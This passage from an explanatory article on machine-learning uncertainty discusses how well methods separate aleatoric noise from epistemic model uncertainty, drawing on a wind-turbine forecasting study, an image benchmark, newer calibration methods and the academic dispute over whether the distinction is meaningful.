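| Conformal prediction | The wrong average coverage | Calibration records exchangeable with the new case | Poor coverage at particular inputs, most shifts, and the cause of the uncertainty |

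## Whether the estimates separate the causes in practice

To check whether a model has divided its uncertainty correctly, we would need to know the true noise and the true mean outcome at each input. Real datasets contain neither, so most researchers instead test whether model uncertainty is higher for unusual inputs, or whether the estimates are higher where the model makes mistakes.

A method can pass both tests without separating noise from model uncertainty. It could report its total uncertainty as both estimates. If that total is higher for unusual inputs and for mistakes, the method passes. The test on unusual inputs also assumes that model uncertainty should rise away from the training data. Grünefeld and colleagues object that whether it should rise depends on which functions are plausible under the model. The quadratic model, for example, correctly had low model uncertainty outside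 its training range.

### Tests with a known answer

Grünefeld and colleagues instead compared a quick estimate of model uncertainty with a careful calculation of the posterior by Markov chain sampling (a family of methods that includes Hamiltonian Monte Carlo). The quick estimate needs only one trained network. It measures how strongly the prediction responds to small changes in the weights, and treats every weight as equally uncertain. On small artificial problems, its rank correlation with the sampling results was between 0.44 and 0.99. A high correlation shows that the estimate agrees with sampling, but not that the posterior describes the world correctly.

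Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (2026), simulate outcomes for real inputs. They choose a prior over functions, draw one function from it, and add noise of a known form to produce the training outcomes. Then they apply Bayes' rule with the same prior, which gives the correct posterior unless the code contains an error or the sampler has not converged. They can therefore compare a method's two estimates with the right values. However, the simulated outcomes are only as realistic as the chosen prior.

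For photographs and text, researchers often ask several people to label the same item and use the spread of the labels as the true noise. This is a rough measure. If 90 per cent of people would call an image a cat, five labellers will all say "cat" 59 per cent of the time, making the measured noise zero.

### The wind-power study: simulated data

Chen and Yu used simulated data to vary the number of training records, the inputs and the training loss one at a time. They simulated the outcome described in the section on noise, $X \sin X + XZ + \varepsilon$, with $X$ between 0 and 10. They compared Bayes by Backprop, Monte Carlo DropConnect and a deep ensemble of five networks, and repeated each test on five random datasets. The table shows the effect of adding training records when $X$ is the only input.

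| Method | Training records | Estimated noise (true value 3.09) | Model uncertainty | Squared error of the mean prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes by Backprop | 100 | 11.10 | 0.44 | 8.88 |
| Bayes by Backprop | 1,000 | 3.27 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| DropConnect | 100 | 3.50 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| DropConnect | 1,000 | 3.62 | 0.37 | 0.12 |
| Deep ensemble | 100 | 3.33 | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| Deep ensemble | 1,000 | 3.19 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

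With 100 records, Bayes by Backprop underestimated the height of the curve's last peak. Its sampled networks all made much the same error, so their predictions varied little and the method had the lowest model uncertainty of the three. The squared error of its mean prediction was about 20 times that uncertainty.

That error went into the noise estimate instead, as the formula for squared residuals predicts. The true noise plus the squared error comes to about 12, and the method estimated 11.1, so the total uncertainty was about right, but the split between model uncertainty and noise was badly wrong. The same network found the peak when it had 1,000 records, so the model class did not cause the error.

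Forecast scores are little help in choosing between different splits of the uncertainty. With 1,000 records, the three methods had almost the same continuous ranked probability score (0.903 to 0.911), but DropConnect's model uncertainty was nearly four times the ensemble's. DropConnect's model uncertainty was also about three times the squared error of its mean prediction, although the two should match on average if the posterior is right.

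The ensemble's model uncertainty depended heavily on the training loss. With 500 records, it was 1.08 under the ordinary likelihood, 0.048 under the beta-weighted loss with $\beta = 0.5$, and 0.096 with $\beta = 1$. The ordinary likelihood also gave worse forecasts, which may justify some of its higher model uncertainty. But the two beta-weighted versions had almost identical forecast scores (0.9065 and 0.9060), although model uncertainty was twice as high with $\beta = 1$ as with $\beta = 0.5$.

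All three methods produced lower noise estimates when they were also given $Z$, which accounts for most of the true noise. Their model uncertainty fell too, for example from 0.25 to 0.07 for Bayes by Backprop, even though the number of records stayed the same. This drop is correct, because less noisy outcomes provide more information about the curve.

Chen and Yu also tested the networks on inputs from 10 to 15, outside the training range. The true curve soon turns upward there, but the predictions of all three methods continued downward. The sampled networks' predictions varied more than before, so the estimated model uncertainty rose, but not nearly enough. The 90 per cent prediction intervals contained only 29.8 to 34.5 per cent of outcomes.

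### The wind-power study: a real turbine

For the second half of the study, Chen and Yu used ten-minute records from one turbine during 2018. They trained on the first 80 per cent of the year and tested on the last 10 per cent. The basic input set contained only the turbine's power output over the previous 100 minutes. A fuller set added wind speed over the same period and at the moment of prediction.

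The variances in the table are in thousandths of the rated output squared. The rated output is 3,600 kW, so a noise variance of 1.16 means a typical scatter of about 120 kW.

| Method | Inputs | Share of training records | Estimated noise | Model uncertainty | Mean squared error | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | power | 100% | 3.11 | 0.116 | 3.09 | 95.5% |
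| Deep ensemble | power and wind | 10% | 0.49 | 0.125 | 0.95 | 92.1% |
| Deep ensemble | power and wind | 100% | 1.16 | 0.078 | 0.75 | 95.5% |
| DropConnect | power | 100% | 3.33 | 0.304 | 3.22 | 95.5% |
| DropConnect | power and wind | 10% | 1.41 | 0.594 | 1.51 | 95.5% |
| DropConnect | power and wind | 100% | 1.72 | 0.350 | 1.10 | 96.9% |
| Bayes by Backprop | power | 100% | 3.10 | 0.010 | 3.09 | 94.8% |
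| Bayes by Backprop | power and wind | 10% | 1.73 | 0.394 | 1.45 | 95.2% |
| Bayes by Backprop | power and wind | 100% | 1.27 | 0.006 | 0.92 | 91.4% |

When wind speed was among the inputs, training on ten times as many records raised the ensemble's noise estimate from 0.49 to 1.16. More records cannot change the true noise, so at least one of these estimates must be wrong. DropConnect's estimate also rose, but Bayes by Backprop's fell.

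The cause seems to be the variance overfitting described earlier. When networks were trained on a tenth of the records, longer training roughly halved their squared error on those records but hardly changed it on others from the same period, and the noise estimate shrank. Chen and Yu compared ensembles after equal numbers of updates to test whether the length of training explained the doubling. The full dataset still gave a higher noise estimate in every run.

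With all the records and wind speed, every method overestimated the noise. The estimates were 38 to 57 per cent higher than the mean squared error on test records. That error includes all of the true noise plus any error in the mean prediction, so apart from sampling error, the true noise cannot exceed it. This check requires held-out outcomes but not the true noise, and it can only detect estimates that are too high.

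Model uncertainty could fall without any new data, so a fall was not reliable evidence that the model had enough data. When Chen and Yu trained Bayes by Backprop on the same tenth of the records for up to four times as long, its model uncertainty dropped from 0.394 to 0.008, almost the figure for the full dataset. The forecasts improved, but coverage fell from 95.2 to 85.5 per cent.

Adding wind speed lowered the noise estimate by 63 per cent for the ensemble, 59 per cent for Bayes by Backprop and 48 per cent for DropConnect. The mean squared error fell further, by 66 to 76 per cent, so the predictions did improve. Most of the improvement came at wind speeds of 6 to 12 metres per second, where a small change in wind makes a large difference to output. However, someone forecasting output ten minutes ahead would not yet know the wind speed at that time, so the lower noise applies only to estimates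 of present output.

Extending the power history from 100 minutes to six hours barely changed the forecast scores. The ensemble's noise estimate stayed the same, but the other two noise estimates rose by 11 and 13 per cent. An extra input cannot raise the true noise on average, so estimation error alone can produce changes of this size. The fall in estimated noise after adding wind speed was several times larger.

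### Two estimates that rise and fall together

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 19 methods of estimating uncertainty about photographs. Twelve of the methods produce a distribution over class probabilities, which the entropy split can divide into noise and model uncertainty. On ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in a thousand categories, the rank correlation between the two estimates was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them. An image with a high noise estimate therefore usually had a high estimate of model uncertainty too.

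Estimates of model uncertainty and noise should be somewhat correlated, because less can be learned from each record when outcomes are noisy. If the kiosk's daily scatter were 20 cones instead of 10, the model uncertainty at 30 °C after ten days would be 82 instead of 22. Ambiguous images are also rarer than clear ones in ImageNet, so a network has fewer training examples of them.

Mucsányi and colleagues estimated how much correlation was unavoidable by comparing the models' uncertainty with the disagreement between human labellers, and arrived at 0.45 at most. The true limit could be higher, because the measure of human disagreement is rough, which tends to lower any correlation with it.

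The way classifiers convert scores into probabilities also contributes. Suppose two networks give an image scores of −0.5 and 0.5, which become probabilities of 0.38 and 0.62. The noise term is 0.96 bits and the model uncertainty is 0.044 bits. If the scores are 3.5 and 4.5 instead, they differ by the same amount, but the probabilities are 0.97 and 0.99. The noise term falls to 0.14 bits and the model uncertainty to 0.003 bits. The same disagreement about the score therefore gives a higher estimate of model uncertainty when the image is ambiguous than when it is clear.

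A high correlation between the estimates of model uncertainty and noise makes separating them less useful, though it doesn't prove that either estimate is wrong. Someone choosing which images to label wants those with high model uncertainty and low noise, but hardly any will have both if the two estimates rank the images in nearly the same order.

Mucsányi and colleagues also checked the estimates separately. Almost every method's best noise estimate had a rank correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with the disagreement between labellers. For model uncertainty, they resorted to the test with unusual inputs, using artificially corrupted photographs. Apart from a specialised detector, the best method was a shallow ensemble, whose members share all but their final layer. When they used the terms of the entropy split instead of its best-performing estimates, the ensemble did no better than a single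 ordinary network.

Estimates were easier to tell apart when they came from two unrelated methods. The specialised detector measured how far an image's features were from those of the training data, and it was uninformative about noise. Its correlation with an ordinary classifier's uncertainty was only 0.15. Mucsányi and colleagues consider such pairs promising, but they had tuned the detector on corruptions of the same kind and strength as those in the test. Its advantage disappeared when the corruption was one level stronger.

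The methods ranked substantially differently on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet in nine of the 13 tasks, so a method's success on a small dataset is weak evidence that it will succeed on a large one. The benchmark also covers only classification by networks with plenty of training data. The two terms might be easier to distinguish when data are scarce and model uncertainty is high.

### Separate outputs and separate corrections

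*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) takes the two estimates from different parts of a model that reads text. Several small add-ons to a shared network answer the same intermediate questions, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service, and their disagreement serves as the estimate of model uncertainty. Another output, trained to predict how much human labellers disagree, estimates the noise.

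On a set of restaurant reviews, one version's noise estimate had a rank correlation of 0.742 with the share of labellers who answered "unknown", compared with 0.345 for a deep ensemble's estimate. The gap was smaller on two other datasets, with 0.183 against 0.112 for emotions and 0.412 against 0.267 for hateful posts. However, the noise output was trained on labellers' disagreement and the ensemble was not, so the comparison mainly shows that having such labels helps.

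Mukherjee and colleagues say that the two signals cannot become identical because they come from different parameters. But both depend on the same features of the text, so they could still be strongly correlated.

Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, keep an existing ensemble and correct its two kinds of uncertainty jointly. Ordinary temperature scaling has only one constant, so it makes every forecast more cautious or every forecast bolder. JUCAL has two. If network $m$ gives an input the scores $f_m$, and $\bar f$ is their average over the networks, the corrected scores are

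$$\frac{\bar f + c_2\,(f_m - \bar f)}{c_1}$$

The method converts these scores to probabilities, which it then averages over the networks. Raising $c_1$ makes each network less confident, while raising $c_2$ makes the networks disagree more without changing their average score.

For example, suppose two networks score two inputs with yes-or-no outcomes. Both give the first input a score of 2, and they give the second scores of 1 and 3, so each input has an average score of 2. The forecasts are 88 per cent for the first input and 84 per cent for the second. With $c_1 = 1$ and $c_2 = 2$, the second input's scores become 0 and 4, and its forecast falls to 74 per cent. The first forecast stays at 88 per cent because the networks agree on that input, whereas temperature scaling would have lowered both forecasts.

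Heiss and colleagues choose the constants that give the best likelihood on validation data. In text classification tests, this reduced the negative log-likelihood by up to 15 per cent compared with the best existing corrections. It also made prediction sets, the lists of labels that should include the right one, up to 20 per cent smaller at the same coverage. A corrected ensemble of five networks could outperform one of 50 with temperature scaling. Heiss and colleagues describe the paper as a preliminary version of ongoing work.

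These results show that the two terms need different corrections, which is evidence that the uncorrected split was wrong. The corrected split could still be wrong, because the validation score is computed only from the combined forecast. If the validation data contain few unfamiliar inputs, they also provide little evidence of how much the networks should disagree on those inputs. Any error shared by all the networks remains, because $c_2$ can only enlarge existing disagreement.

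### The dispute over the distinction

Some researchers blame poor estimates for these failures, and others blame the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty itself. Bickford Smith and colleagues argue that the field needs separate names for a model's uncertainty, the effect of new data on it, the quality of its predictions and the spread of real outcomes. Researchers use the same two words for all of these, so they evaluate methods against the wrong target.

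In an earlier version of the paper, Bickford Smith and colleagues listed three "spurious associations" in the usual view, which links a model's uncertainty to the process that generates the data, randomness in the weights to the possibility of reducing uncertainty, and a model's own estimates to its actual performance. Chen and Yu's first simulated test illustrates the problem, because the noise term of 11.1 was only the model's estimate, and the true noise was 3.09.

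Their alternative defines uncertainty as the expected loss, under the model, of the best available action in a given decision. The reducible part is the expected fall in that loss after collecting a specified set of new data. At the kiosk, after one day at 20 °C, the forecast for 30 °C has a total variance of 280. Ten more days at 20 °C would reduce it to 120, so the uncertainty reducible by those ten days is 160. Ten days at 30 °C would give a different figure. Bickford Smith and colleagues accept that mutual information can be useful for choosing new data even when it is a poor estimate of what researchers say it measures.

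Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* that popular definitions of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty contradict each other. In the earlier case of networks split between probabilities of 0 and 1, epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum if it means disagreement between the networks, but not if it means ignorance of the probability. Kirchhof et al. propose a range of uncertainties, each tied to a practical task. In *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025), they add that two numbers are too limited for a system that converses with a user and can resolve some uncertainty by asking questions.

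Aldoma, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough*, argue for three sources of uncertainty instead of two, adding uncertainty about the domain. The added source resembles the third category that Zhu and Laptev proposed in 2017.

*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives a proof of the complaint about definitions. Suppose every training record comes from region A, where the outcome is a fair coin toss. In region B, the outcome is always 0 or always 1, depending on a hidden switch that has no effect in A. Before any data is collected in B, a forecast for it has one bit of uncertainty. All of it is mutual information, because knowing the switch would settle the outcome. Yet this uncertainty would stay the same however many records were added from A, and a single record from B would remove it.

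The standard measure therefore counts the whole bit as epistemic, but the usual definition of epistemic uncertainty, as uncertainty that disappears with more training data, excludes it. Young proves that no classification can satisfy both the measure and the definition. The kiosk's second weight, which affected sales only above 30 °C, had the same property. Young proposes splitting epistemic uncertainty into a part that more of the same data can reduce and a part that only data from elsewhere can reduce.

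The contradiction is strict only if region B never appears in training, but a small overlap helps little in practice. If one record in a thousand comes from B, the expected uncertainty after 1,000 records is still 0.37 bits.

Young also shows that an ensemble can miss this uncertainty. Networks that have learned from many problems of this kind would all correctly forecast 50–50 for region B. Because they agree, the split counts the whole bit of uncertainty as noise. In a simple model that fits every training record exactly, the disagreement reflects the scale of the random starting weights, and doubling that scale quadruples the variance.

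Chen and Yu prove that new evidence cannot raise the epistemic term on average if outcomes are independent once the hidden quantity is known. In another of Young's examples, extra data from familiar inputs do increase the term, but the outcomes remain related even when the hidden quantity is known, which the paper's basic definition rules out.

Sale, Kotelevskii, Panov and Hüllermeier defend the distinction in *The Aleatoric-Epistemic Dichotomy of Uncertainty is Meaningful and Indispensable for Machine Learning* (2026). According to Alamri and colleagues, the paper's main premise is that uncertainty is reducible or irreducible only relative to a stated modelling set-up, which specifies what may change, such as the amount of data, the inputs or the model class. The same uncertainty can then be aleatoric in one set-up and epistemic in another without contradiction. On this view, the critics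 have found "flaws of particular mathematical frameworks" that do not undermine the distinction.

This answers the charge of contradiction. The uncertainty caused by the courier's unmeasured rain is noise if the inputs are fixed, but reducible if rain can be added to them. This view also fits Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's older definition, which depends on whether the modeller sees a possibility of reducing the uncertainty. Gruber and colleagues similarly say that reducibility depends on what counts as knowledge.

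Young replies to the claim that epistemic uncertainty need only be reducible in principle. If data of any kind may count towards reducing it, the definition no longer conflicts with the measure, but people don't use that definition. Researchers sample more at inputs with high epistemic uncertainty, and they test their estimates by checking that the estimates fall as the training set grows. Both practices assume more data of the same kind.

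Alamri and colleagues take a position between the two sides. They keep the terms but require anyone who calls uncertainty reducible to name the resource that would reduce it: data, computation or a larger model class. In one of their experiments, networks with only one or two hidden units could not fit a curved boundary between two classes, and were more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted. More data did not remove this excess uncertainty, so it would count as noise under the usual view, but wider networks did remove it.

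They also warn against judging a resource by whether it makes the model more certain. In another experiment, a flexible network trained on few records was overconfident, and more records made its forecasts both more uncertain and closer to the truth. A forecast's certainty also does not show whether it is accurate. If the true probability of an event is 0.7, a forecast of 0.3 has exactly the right entropy but favours the less likely outcome.

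The distinction is useful, as its defenders say. For the turbine, collecting more records and installing a wind gauge are different investments, and it makes sense to ask what each would achieve. But the defenders' argument depends on stating the set-up, which the standard formulas leave out. The formulas give the kiosk owner the same two numbers whether or not the owner can collect data from hotter days. Stating the set-up clearly also would not correct a biased estimate, such as the noise figure of 11.1 in the simulated test.
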